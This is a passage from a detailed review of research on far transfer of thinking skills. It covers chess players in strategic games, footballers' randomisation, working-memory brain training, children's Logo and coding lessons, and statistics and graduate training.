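Palacios-Huerta and Volij also found evidence that beliefs about the opponent matter. In a laboratory follow-up, chess players stopped at once less often when they faced students than when they faced other chess players. Students stopped at once about ten times as often when they faced chess players as when they faced other students. The students had not gained any chess skill, so the difference came from knowing whom they were playing.

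Beliefs and generosity could explain the gap between Spain and the United States if Spanish and American players expected different things of their opponents. Levitt and colleagues suggest that American tournament players are used to cooperating, since they often agree draws in advance or split prize money. One Grandmaster explained his choice by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." The procedures also differed slightly. The Spanish players knew that they faced another chess player, while the Americans only had good reason to assume it. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

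Stopping at once is not in itself a sign of good strategy. The American players who passed were responding well to their opponents. Even in Spain, the advantage of stopping is doubtful. Eleven International and Federation Masters passed at move 1 and earned an average payoff of 5.8, compared with 4 for stopping, though eleven games are too few to prove much.

### Counting to 100

Levitt and colleagues also gave their players a purer test, Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so there is no growing prize to share, and a player in a winning position can force the win whatever the opponent does.

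In one version, players may add any number from 1 to 9. A player who brings the total to 90 is certain to win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99, from which the player can reach 100. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on down to 10. In the other version, players may add up to 10. The same reasoning then gives winning totals that are not round numbers (89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1), and the first player can win by opening with 1.

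In the first version, 57% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes after that. In the second, harder version, only 13% had a player who opened with 1 and did the same. In nearly two thirds of the harder games, neither player solved the game until the total reached 78 or 89. Grandmasters did somewhat better than others, but even they found the winning first move in the harder version only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for untitled players rated below 2,000. Levitt and colleagues found this difference only marginally significant.

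The skill was fragile and varied with what pairs had played before. Pairs who had already played the easier version solved the harder one by its second winning total about 30% of the time, roughly double the rate of those who hadn't. Playing the centipede game first seemed to make performance worse. Only 6% of those pairs solved the harder race on the first move, compared with 20% of pairs who started with the races. Levitt and colleagues suspect that the centipede game put players in a cooperative frame of mind, although the players may also have been tired.

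The best evidence against treating the centipede game as a test of skill comes from the 15 players who made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none ended it on their first move.

No non-players took part in the experiment, so Levitt and colleagues could only compare their results with earlier studies of similar but shorter games. In one of these, 14% of ordinary subjects found the solution on their first move, about the same share as among the chess players. The chess players' race was harder because it required more steps, so they may still have been better, but these results don't show that years of chess gave them an advantage.

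In another study, chess players were clearly better at planning than students. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, gave 25 strong Argentine players and 25 psychology students the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people plan how to move balls between pegs to match a picture. The players solved 98% of the problems and the students 72%. The players also chose a larger, later payment over a smaller, earlier one about twice as often as the students did. An earlier study that limited thinking time found no difference on the same puzzle, so part of the players' advantage may be a willingness to think for longer. Lessons did not make the Bangladeshi children more patient, so patience may be one of the reasons people become strong players, though 30 hours of lessons is far less than the time a strong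 player spends on chess.

### Footballers and unpredictability

A similar dispute arose over another strategic skill, being unpredictable. Suppose a penalty taker scores 50% of the time when both players choose the left, 70% when both choose the right, and 90% when the goalkeeper goes the wrong way. If the kicker always shoots to the same side, the goalkeeper can dive that way every time and hold the scoring rate to 50% on the left or 70% on the right. A kicker who shoots left a third of the time, at random, scores about 77% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. The kicker has to choose each side in the right proportion and in an order with no pattern. People find it difficult to avoid a pattern because they tend to switch sides too often.

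In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers and college students play two games in a laboratory. The first was an abstract game with the same structure as a penalty kick, and the second was an unfamiliar card game with four choices. In the card game, the best strategy is to play one particular card 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. The footballers came very close to the theoretical proportions in both games, and their choices showed no obvious pattern from one round to the next. The students were much further off. If the result is right, it is a striking case of transfer from penalty kicks to a new card game.

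Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce that result. They tested American professional footballers, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and college students, and none of the four groups came close to the theoretical strategy. The poker players' failure is especially hard to reconcile with transfer, since bluffing is part of their job. The researchers also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and fill in questionnaires. They concluded that the professionals probably could randomise in their own game but could not apply that skill in the laboratory.

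In the same year the economist John Wooders re-examined the original data in *Does Experience Teach?* The footballers' overall proportions were close to ideal, but partly because a player who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Truly random choices would not show this pattern, and an opponent who noticed it could exploit it. By Wooders's measures, the students were closer to random play than the professionals were.

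In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so generosity cannot make both better off. That largely rules out the explanations that complicated the centipede dispute. Even so, the only positive result came from one group of professionals, and it looks weaker when examined closely.

A chess title or a football career is therefore a poor guide to how someone will play a different game. People with either are likely to be more able and perhaps more patient than average, but they may not recognise that a new game calls for a skill they already have. Many of the chess players could reason backwards when the totals ended in zero but failed when they didn't. To predict whether players who can find a selfish strategy will use it, we would also need to know whom they think they are playing and how much they care about the other person's winnings.

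## Working-memory and brain training

Brain training is meant to train the mind directly, whereas chess lessons would do so as a by-product. It exercises a capacity that most kinds of thinking seem to share, usually working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while doing something with it. A child adding 27 and 48 mentally has to remember the 5 while carrying the 1, and a chess player has to keep an imagined position in mind while looking for the reply.

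People with a larger working memory tend to do better at reasoning, at school and at work. If reasoning draws on working memory, and practice can enlarge working memory, then practice should improve reasoning and everything else that depends on working memory. People also wouldn't have to recognise when to use the larger memory, whereas the chess players had to recognise when to reason backwards in Race to 100.

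The argument for brain training assumes that practice enlarges working-memory capacity, which is doubtful. Someone who practises memorising digits may only learn to group them into dates, which doesn't help them remember a chess position.

### The dual n-back task

In an n-back task, a person follows a series of items and signals whenever the current one matches the item *n* places earlier. In a 2-back series that begins K, T, K, the second K is a match. In the dual version, the person tracks spoken letters and the position of a square on a screen at the same time. As the person improves, *n* goes up, so the task stays difficult.

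The psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues had young adults practise this for about 25 minutes a day, for up to 19 days. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), they reported that the training raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In one widely used test, Raven's matrices, people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern, a task that looks nothing like n-back. Those who trained for longer gained more. This seems like strong evidence because familiarity with the test can't explain it, though people who train longer may also expect more improvement and try harder on the final test.

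Later attempts often found smaller effects or none. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues pooled the n-back studies and put the average gain in fluid intelligence at 0.24 standard deviations. A year later, Michael Dougherty and colleagues showed that the gain disappeared in studies with active control groups. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) describes both analyses.

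In 2011, Jaeggi and colleagues also argued that the training works for some people even if the average effect is small, because those who improved most at n-back also gained most on reasoning tests. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala (2023) reply that this correlation can appear without any transfer. For instance, anyone who is unusually alert on the day of the final tests will do better at both n-back and reasoning.

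Small samples made the early results look better than they were. Half the groups in Sala and colleagues' collection had about 20 people or fewer. With 20 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/20) = 0.32 standard deviations, and a difference has to be roughly twice that, 0.64, to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is 0.1, a study of this size can only reach significance by greatly overestimating it. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group, and almost no study had that many.

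### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. The average still contains some chance error. If one meta-analysis finds a benefit of 0.13 in children and another finds 0.08 in adults, the difference may mean nothing. A second-order meta-analysis uses such averages as its data and estimates how much they really differ:

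true variance = observed variance between the averages − variance expected from chance

Sala and colleagues applied this to 1,555 effects from 332 samples, with a total of 21,968 participants. Their first two models cover working-memory training in typically developing children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. One estimates near transfer to other memory tasks, and the other estimates far transfer to tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed. The third model adds far transfer from video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks.

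| Average effect, in standard deviations | Working memory, near transfer | Working memory, far transfer | All programmes, far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples (with active controls) | 99 (62) | 119 (70) | 233 (134) |
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active controls only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active controls, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

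Near transfer remains after both corrections, and its size varies by population. The observed variance between the four populations was 0.0112, of which chance accounted for only 0.0028. Typically developing children gained more than adults. For far transfer, the four averages were 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. Their variance was 0.00004, below the 0.0016 or so expected from chance alone, so there is no sign that training produces more far transfer in one population than another.

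Publication bias arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so under this bias the published small studies will report bigger benefits than the large ones. Sala and colleagues corrected for this mainly by fitting a line through the results and using it to estimate what a study with no sampling error would have found. The method involves some discretion. For action video games it gave an implausible −0.42, so they switched to another method, and where they found no evidence of a real effect, they generally chose the estimate closest to zero.

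A final figure of exactly 0.00 is therefore too precise. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these choices, because restricting the analysis to active controls is enough to bring far transfer down to 0.03 or 0.04. When Sala and colleagues directly pooled all the working-memory samples with active controls, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.07, so even the upper limit is a very small benefit.

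People who train their working memory get better at other memory tasks, but hardly any better at reasoning. If their capacity had grown, their reasoning should have improved too. Sala and colleagues therefore suspect that trainees learn how to handle a certain type of memory task, much like the person who groups digits into dates.

They also call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", which is more than their data can support. They included only tests taken immediately after training, because few studies had followed people for longer. An average also can't rule out a benefit for a minority. If one person in ten gained 0.3 and the rest gained nothing, the mean would be 0.03, which is what the studies with active controls found. Gobet and Sala argue that if the mean effect is zero, any group that gains must be balanced by another that the training harms, which they consider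 absurd, but this applies only if the mean is exactly zero.

### What makes a comparison fair

Apparent far transfer shrinks as comparisons become fairer, both in n-back research and in the table. Researchers still disagree about what makes a comparison fair, and this disagreement also matters for experiments on language models.

Gobet and Sala want the control activity to be as demanding as the training and to create the same expectation of improvement, but without the component being tested. An adaptive visual search task, which gets harder as participants improve, would qualify, but the questionnaires that a laboratory in Padua often gave its control groups would not. In nearly all of its studies of older adults, the laboratory reported medium to large benefits from one working-memory programme on both near and far tests. Another team compared the same programme with adaptive visual search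 and found a small gain on memory tasks and none on far tests.

Au and colleagues argued in 2020 that it makes no meaningful difference whether controls are active or passive. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis mixed near with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. They put the placebo effect in working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most, and only on tests of far transfer. This is a little odd, since people who expect memory training to work should also try harder on memory tests. But in children, Sala and Gobet found almost the same near transfer with active controls (0.44) as with passive ones (0.46). Expectation may not be the only reason active controls matter.

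A control group can also hide transfer if its own training improves the skill being tested. Bigand and Tillmann (2021) argue this about music lessons in *Near and far transfer*, using data from Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis, which found a benefit of 0.18 overall but only 0.06 against active controls. In some of those studies, the control children practised picking out the sounds in words and then took a test of that skill, so a music pupil who only matched them on the test would count as showing no transfer.

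Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons between music pupils and children who had practised the tested skill or something very close to it. They then removed the studies without a pre-test and seven outlying results. The average benefit of music lessons in the remaining data was 0.23. In the 21 removed comparisons, the music pupils scored 0.13 lower than the other children, a difference that could be due to chance.

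Their objection is sound, and it makes music the least settled case in this literature. But the estimate of 0.23 combines comparisons with active and passive controls, so it doesn't replace the earlier 0.06. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between the two types of control, but that doesn't show that they give the same result. The estimate also depends heavily on which results an analyst includes. From one 1999 study, a meta-analysis favourable to music included six effects between 0.37 and 0.78, while Sala and Gobet included a single effect of 0.19.

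### First-graders in Mainz

The best evidence for far transfer from working-memory training comes from a trial with much longer follow-up. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) studied 572 first-graders, aged six and seven, in Mainz, Germany. They randomly assigned 15 classes to 25 daily sessions of computerised training, about half an hour each, and 16 classes to their ordinary lessons, mostly mathematics and German. The teachers presented the training as normal schoolwork, and the children didn't know they were in an experiment.

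| Gain over ordinary lessons, in standard deviations | 4–5 weeks later | 6 months later | 12–13 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Raven's matrices | Not significant | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Holding back an impulsive response | Not significant | Not significant | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | None | None | None |

Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the *Gymnasium*, the academic type of secondary school that leads to university.

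Berger and colleagues suggest that a better working memory helps children learn more from each later lesson, so the benefits accumulate. If this is right, most earlier studies stopped testing too soon. The trained children did no worse on any test despite missing 25 ordinary lessons.

The comparison still isn't as fair as one with an active control. Ordinary lessons are demanding but not new, whereas the trained children had computers and a research assistant in the room. Berger and colleagues can't exclude a placebo effect, though they think it unlikely to be large, because excitement should fade over a year and not favour geometry over arithmetic. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out another explanation they also raise. Whole classes trained together and normally kept the same classmates and teacher for four years, so a calmer class or a more hopeful teacher could also have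 produced growing benefits.

Eight of the ten training tasks involved remembering positions and shapes. Geometry and Raven's matrices both rely on that kind of memory, so these gains are closer to the trained skills than they seem and are consistent with Thorndike's theory. The gain on Raven's matrices is also no longer significant under the strictest correction Berger and colleagues made for testing multiple outcomes.

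The *Gymnasium* result is the hardest to dismiss, because it concerns a real decision with lasting consequences, but it is imprecise. Berger and colleagues had school-choice data for 393 of the 572 children, and after allowing for the small number of classes, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 29 percentage points. For a rise of 16 points, whatever decides a child's school would have to shift by nearly half a standard deviation, which is more than the training improved geometry or reasoning. The true effect is probably smaller, or part of it came from something other than the abilities tested.

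### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

The largest trial of brain training, ACTIVE, began in 1998 with 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to a control group that received none. One group learned memory techniques, and another practised reasoning about problems with a serial pattern. The third did "speed training", taking in increasingly complex scenes in less and less time. Each course had up to ten sessions, and some participants had booster sessions one and three years later.

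*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) linked 2,021 of these people to their medical insurance records. In the control group, 48.7% were eventually diagnosed with dementia, compared with 39.8% of those assigned to speed training with boosters. The hazard ratio was 0.75, meaning the speed-training group's rate of new diagnoses at any given time was about 25% lower. Speed training without boosters made no difference (hazard ratio 1.01), and neither memory nor reasoning training had a significant effect.

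*Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, reports a 25% reduction in dementia diagnoses among people given speed training with booster sessions. For everyone assigned to speed training, with or without boosters, the reduction was 13% and not statistically significant. Only people who had attended at least eight of the first ten sessions were eligible for boosters, and they may be healthier or more conscientious than average. The researchers chose among them at random, so it is fairer to compare those who got boosters with those who were eligible but not chosen. In that comparison, the reduction was 19%, at the edge of significance.

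Delaying dementia would be valuable whatever the mechanism, but training could postpone a diagnosis without making anyone better at solving unfamiliar problems. A diagnosis depends on the progress of the disease, whether relatives notice a decline and whether the person sees a doctor. Supporters of speed training also point to everyday benefits. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a paper on a later brain-training trial, cites research reporting 48% fewer at-fault car collisions. But driving depends on spotting things quickly at the edge of vision, so it resembles the training much more than planning or negotiation does. Gobet and Sala, writing before the 20-year results, saw no compelling evidence of far transfer in ACTIVE.

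The people who had practised reasoning are more relevant here. Right after the course, 74% had reliably improved at reasoning problems, and the group was still ahead ten years later. After twenty years, their rate of dementia diagnosis was not reliably lower than that of people who had no training.

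## Programming lessons and children's planning

Memory training exercises an ability that planning may depend on, whereas programming is itself a kind of planning. A programmer has to find steps that reach a goal and write them down exactly enough for a machine to follow. Programming lessons are also the closest human parallel to training a language model on code.

The best-known argument for programming lessons comes from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped create Logo, a programming language for children. In Logo, a child types commands to move a "turtle" that draws a line as it travels around the screen. To draw a house, the child might write short procedures for a square and a triangle, then combine them. If the roof lands inside the walls, the child has to work out which command sent the turtle the wrong way. In his 1980 book *Mindstorms*,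 Papert argued that this teaches children to break problems into parts and to treat mistakes as things to find and fix. He also thought having to spell out every step would start children on "an exploration about how they themselves think".

Papert expected all this to happen mostly without lessons, through the children's own projects. In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, Pea and Kurland (1984) considered it plausible that programming can improve thinking if a teacher uses it to teach thinking skills. They set out to test the stronger claim that programming will improve thinking when children are left to explore.

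### Scheduling the classroom chores

Their first study took place in 1981–82 at a private school in Manhattan, where pupils in two classes each spent about 30 hours on Logo over the year. The teachers gave some simple instruction at the start and then mostly answered questions. Pea and Kurland tested 16 of these pupils and 16 from classes that did no programming. Half of each group were 8 or 9 years old, and half were 11 or 12.

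Each child looked at a map of an imaginary classroom and planned how one person could do six chores by the shortest route. The chores included watering plants, washing five tables and pushing in 17 chairs. The child traced the route with a pointer while thinking aloud, and could keep trying for a shorter one. Finishing one chore before starting the next meant crossing the room repeatedly. Children improved their plans by splitting the chores into separate acts and regrouping them by place, which is the kind of skill Papert expected Logo to teach. For example, they washed a table and pushed in its chairs on the same visit.

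Pea and Kurland scored each plan by its length:

route efficiency = 100 − 100 × (length of the plan − shortest possible length) ÷ shortest possible length

A plan 20% longer than necessary therefore scores 80. Scores could slightly exceed 100 because the researchers had to estimate the distance for any chores a child forgot. These are the averages for each child's last plan:

| Group | First session | Four months later | Gain |
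|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 8–9, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Ages 8–9, no programming | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Ages 11–12, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
| Ages 11–12, no programming | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

The Logo pupils were ahead in both sessions, but the other pupils improved slightly more from the first to the second. The Logo pupils' early lead may have come from programming, which they had already been doing for two months by the first session. But Pea and Kurland had picked pupils who had spent a lot of time programming, so these pupils may have been more interested or more able to begin with.

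The differences between programmers and non-programmers were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence on its own, because with 16 children in each group and the strict threshold that Pea and Kurland used, a difference had to be close to a full standard deviation to be significant. But they also analysed what the children said while planning, and found no sign that the Logo pupils thought more about their overall approach or moved more flexibly between a plan's outline and its details.

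The next year, Pea and Kurland made the task much more like programming. The child dictated commands such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the sponge" for a one-armed robot in a computer simulation. The computer immediately rejected impossible commands and explained the problem. Each child made three plans and, after each one, learned how long the robot would take. Half the children could also step through the robot's route on the screen. Pea and Kurland predicted that programmers would make faster plans, use the feedback more, think longer at the start and refine their first plan instead of starting over.

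None of these predictions were correct for the 64 pupils they tested at the end of the school year, half of them programmers. On the third plan, the programmers' robots needed about 1,162 seconds on average and the other children's about 1,135. The best possible time was 900 seconds, and adults with no programming experience averaged 979, so both groups had plenty of room to improve.

Pea and Kurland could not rule out that 30 hours was too little or that Logo was the wrong tool, but they mainly blamed the teaching method. A child who wants to draw a house can try commands until the picture looks right, without planning. Education Week (1983) reported that Papert would meet officials of Bank Street College, where Pea and Kurland worked, to discuss how the findings could improve Logo.

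Many pupils may also have learned too little programming for anything to transfer. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) found that many high-school students had only a rudimentary understanding of programming even after two years of classes.

### Teaching children to debug

In 1988 the psychologists David Klahr and Sharon Carver reported a much more encouraging result. Their group's pilot studies had found that pupils in two Logo courses did not work out effective ways of debugging (finding and correcting errors in a program) on their own. So they analysed what a skilled debugger does and taught it as an explicit procedure.

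The pupil first compares what the program did with what it was meant to do and describes the difference. Before changing a command and running the program again, the pupil asks what kind of error could cause that difference and uses the structure of the program to narrow down where it must be. If the turtle has drawn the house correctly except for a tilted roof, the error is probably a wrong angle in or just before the triangle procedure, so the pupil does not need to read the commands for the walls.

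Pupils who learned this procedure also became better at correcting written instructions unrelated to computers. For example, if directions for laying a table put the forks on the wrong side, a child who has learned to start from what went wrong can go straight to the lines about forks, while an untrained child may read every line from the top or rewrite the whole thing.

The Logo classrooms had given pupils many errors to fix but no method for fixing them. More teaching alone doesn't seem to be enough, because in Pea and Kurland's second year teachers gave regular group lessons on programming concepts and techniques in Logo, with no effect on planning. Klahr and Carver taught a method for fixing errors in any list of steps, so the trained task and the new one shared an identical element in Thorndike's sense. Their result supports the claim that programming *can* improve thinking, but it concerns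 repairing a plan somebody else has written. Making a plan from nothing is a different task, and nobody had taught these pupils a procedure for it.

Other Logo research also moved from disappointing early findings on the transfer of thinking skills to more positive later ones, according to *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*, a German review by De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992). One of the positive studies, *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment* (1990), attributes its results partly to explicit and complete teaching. It also suggests that Logo may help children less with planning than with forming a mental picture of a problem, possibly because ordinary schoolwork already gives them practice at planning.

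### The average of 105 studies

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 539 effects from 105 studies with 9,139 participants, from young children to university students. On average, people who learned to program scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. The advantage was 0.75 on tests of programming skill (near transfer), though only 13 studies measured this, and 0.47 on everything else (far transfer).

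That is large for far transfer, and larger than the average for chess lessons. As with chess, it depends heavily on the comparison group. Far transfer was 0.64 against untreated control groups and 0.15 against treated ones, and about 70% of all the effects came from comparisons with untreated groups.

The true benefit may lie between these two numbers. Scherer and colleagues counted a control group as treated only if it received other training aimed at a cognitive skill. In one study, for example, the control children had lessons in reasoning and then took a reasoning test. Such a comparison could hide a real benefit of programming, as Bigand and Tillmann argued about music. But the untreated groups mostly had ordinary lessons or nothing special, so the 0.64 includes any effect of novelty and enthusiasm.

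There are other reasons to distrust the higher figure. Ten of the effects were between 2.1 and 8.6 standard deviations, which is hard to believe of any school course. Without them, the estimate for far transfer drops from 0.47 to 0.39. Courses also ranged from 2 to 120 hours, but longer ones had no larger effects than shorter ones. If the programming itself improved children's thinking, we might expect more of it to help more, though a comparison across such different studies could easily miss this.

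Scherer and colleagues found the largest benefits for creative thinking (0.73) and mathematics (0.57), a smaller benefit for reasoning (0.37), and none for literacy. They had no separate category for planning, so their averages can't show whether the Logo results were typical.

### Eight hours of coding for six-year-olds

The positive evidence on planning comes mainly from Barbara Arfé's group at the University of Padua. *The effects of coding on children's planning and inhibition skills* (Arfé and Vardanega, 2020) reports a trial with 179 first-graders. The researchers randomly assigned five classes to eight hours of coding over four weeks and five to standard lessons in science and technology. The coding classes used Code.org, a website where children arrange blocks of commands to guide a character to a target.

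The children took two planning tests before and after the course. The first was the Tower of London, the ball-and-peg puzzle that the Argentine chess players solved well. In the second, the Elithorn maze, a child traces a path through a lattice and must pass through a given number of dots without turning back. The children who had coded got better at both tests, spent longer planning, and improved at holding back impulsive responses. Five weeks later the researchers retested 44 of them, but no control children, so the follow-up can't separate a lasting benefit from familiarity with the tests.

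In *The cognitive effects of computational thinking*, Montuori, Gambarota and colleagues (2024) list an effect of 1.27 standard deviations on planning for this trial, which would be extraordinary for eight hours of lessons. The average effect on planning in their meta-analysis is only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.51. The lower figure is more useful because it subtracts the control group's gain and averages over each trial's planning measures. However, it comes from only three samples, with 297 children in total. Arfé's group ran all three trials, and Arfé is also an author of the meta-analysis.

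*Age-related effects of coding interventions* (Montuori, Pozzan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the same group, with 273 first-graders and 164 fourth-graders. After eight hours of coding, performance on the Tower of London puzzle rose by 1.44 standard deviations in the younger children and 0.91 in the older ones, and the coding groups gained more than the controls. The first-graders improved at coding itself by 1.53 standard deviations, hardly more than on the puzzle, which would be very odd if the puzzle were a test of general ability far removed from coding. Part of the gain on both coding and the puzzle probably comes from taking the same test twice. The finding has now held up across several hundred children, but an independent team still needs to reproduce it.

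### Puzzles and everyday plans

In both a Code.org exercise and the Tower of London test, the child can see the goal, knows every permitted move and has to put a few moves in the right order. Neither requires the child to decide which goal matters, guess how long something will take or allow for what other people might do, all of which are part of planning a weekend's homework.

Still, resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because Pea and Kurland's robot task was even more like programming and their Logo pupils did no better at it. One difference is that Code.org sets puzzles with a definite target, which reward thinking ahead, while the Logo pupils chose their own projects and could change the target to suit the result. The Padua children were also mostly younger, at an age when planning develops quickly. And they took longer to plan after the course, whereas the Logo pupils spent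 no longer thinking than their classmates. My reading of the Padua results would be less grand than "better planners":

 coding lessons may have taught six-year-olds to stop and think before the first move. That habit would help with many puzzles and perhaps outside them, but it is a change in disposition at least as much as in ability.

A few small trials have used problems closer to daily life, and Montuori and colleagues describe mixed results. In one, 28 children aged four and five were no better at choosing solutions to real-life problems in picture stories after eight hours of Code.org. In another, 40 preschoolers either built and programmed robots for 32 hours or spent the time on shared reading and creative activities, and the robot group improved more on a test of everyday problems. A third trial, of 34 teenagers with mild intellectual disabilities, found gains on tasks such as planning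 how to wash dishes or make pasta. But the course used no computers and included practice at solving problems in stories, so it was partly direct training for the test.

The fairest comparison in the review tested reasoning, not planning. Researchers randomly assigned 174 fourth-graders from disadvantaged backgrounds to 20 hours of coding, a mathematics programme or a reading programme. Only the coding group improved at computational thinking, the kind of problem-solving that programming requires. All three groups improved equally on a test of abstract patterns.

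## Statistics courses and extra years of school: where transfer occurred

Klahr and Carver's debugging lessons carried over because they taught a method that works on any list of instructions. Some principles of statistics apply even more widely. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, argued that Thorndike's followers had given up on general rules too early. They thought defenders of Latin and logic had probably been right that abstract rules can improve everyday thinking, but had picked the wrong rules to teach.

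### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

Nisbett's group began with the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample tends to resemble its population more closely than a small one. Suppose that 70% of the gumballs in an urn are blue. The typical error (standard deviation) in the share of blue gumballs in a random sample is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ sample size)

That is 23 percentage points for a sample of four and 9 points for a sample of 25.

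In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught this principle to adults and high-school pupils in New Jersey. One group read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples from an urn, a second read three worked examples about everyday matters, and a third did both. The longest version took about 25 minutes.

All 347 participants, trained or not, then wrote answers to a set of everyday problems. In one, a high-school student is choosing between two colleges, and his impressions from a short visit conflict with what his friends there have told him. In a statistical answer, the participant points out that the visit is a small sample of college life and that the friends have a much larger one.

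| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation, urn and examples | 64% | 71% |

The one-sentence definition made no reliable difference, so the longer training did more than remind people of what they already knew. The training also helped about equally with lotteries, car repairs and choosing a college, even though all the worked examples were about objectively measurable things. In a second experiment, with 166 students, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. Trained students gave statistical answers 72 to 81% of the time, compared with 53% for untrained students, and no group did especially well on the kind of problem it had studied.

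People who learn a rule may also apply it where it doesn't belong. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven questions where it would be wrong to criticize the sample size. On three of them, about 16% of trained people made that criticism in the first experiment, compared with 10% of untrained people. On the other four, training made little difference.

These results are impressive for such a short lesson, but the test was favourable. It came straight after the training, and the researchers had deliberately chosen problems that some untrained people already answered statistically. Trained participants also read in the test booklet that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint that a student choosing a college would not get.

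### A telephone survey about sport

In the fourth experiment, Fong and colleagues removed the hint. They picked 193 men at random from a large introductory statistics course at Michigan and telephoned half in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport and began with real opinion questions. None of the men voiced any suspicion that the call was related to their course.

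She then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many people suggest that success has made him lazy. The statistical explanation is that players who win such an award have usually been lucky as well as good, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. If seasons are equally variable, the expected second result is:

league average + correlation between seasons × (first result − league average)

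Suppose the league's batting average is .260, a rookie hit .320, and the correlation between players' averages in consecutive seasons is 0.5. His expected average next year is .290, which is still good but looks like a decline.

The share of men who gave a statistical answer to this question rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. On a question about why batting averages are so high two weeks into a season, the share rose from 50% to 70%. Fong and colleagues could not explain why the course made no difference on two other questions, one about the best tie-breaker for a stronger squash player and one about a large study of marriage and athletic performance.

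The survey is the better evidence of transfer because nothing in it pointed to statistics. It had no comparison group outside the course, so a term at university may account for part of the rise, though a term alone seems unlikely to have doubled the number of statistical answers. Most of the men still didn't think of statistics when asked about the rookie.

Later work partly shows how long such effects last. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett tested people two weeks after a short lesson. They still reasoned better than untrained people about subjects the lesson had not covered, but by then they did better on the subject they had studied than on others. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) describes the usual benefits of training against biases as fairly modest and typically lasting a few weeks.

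### What different degrees teach

If people learn the rules their subject uses, students of different subjects should improve at different kinds of reasoning. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested this in the 1980s in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, with Michigan graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. They compared first-year and third-year students, then retested the first-years two years later.

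Psychology and medical students became much better at statistical reasoning and at spotting flaws in evidence. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* illustrates one such flaw with a slimming club. Of the 138 people who joined, the 81 who stayed for three months lost an average of 9.7 pounds. The club may not have caused the weight loss, because members who weren't losing weight were more likely to leave. Psychologists and doctors regularly face this problem, whereas chemists can usually control what goes into the flask. Chemistry students did not improve on any kind of reasoning in the study, although the first-year group had only 31 people.

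Psychology, medical and law students also improved at conditional reasoning, or working out what follows from an "if" rule. Lehman and colleagues had expected this of law students, because lawyers constantly work with rules about what someone may or must do under certain conditions.

*A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Undergraduate Education on Reasoning* (Lehman and Nisbett, 1990) followed undergraduates in different fields from their first year to their fourth. The groups started with similar scores on the reasoning tests and on the SAT, the American college entrance test. By the fourth year, students of psychology and other social sciences had improved greatly at statistical and methodological reasoning. Students of the natural sciences and humanities had improved significantly at conditional reasoning.

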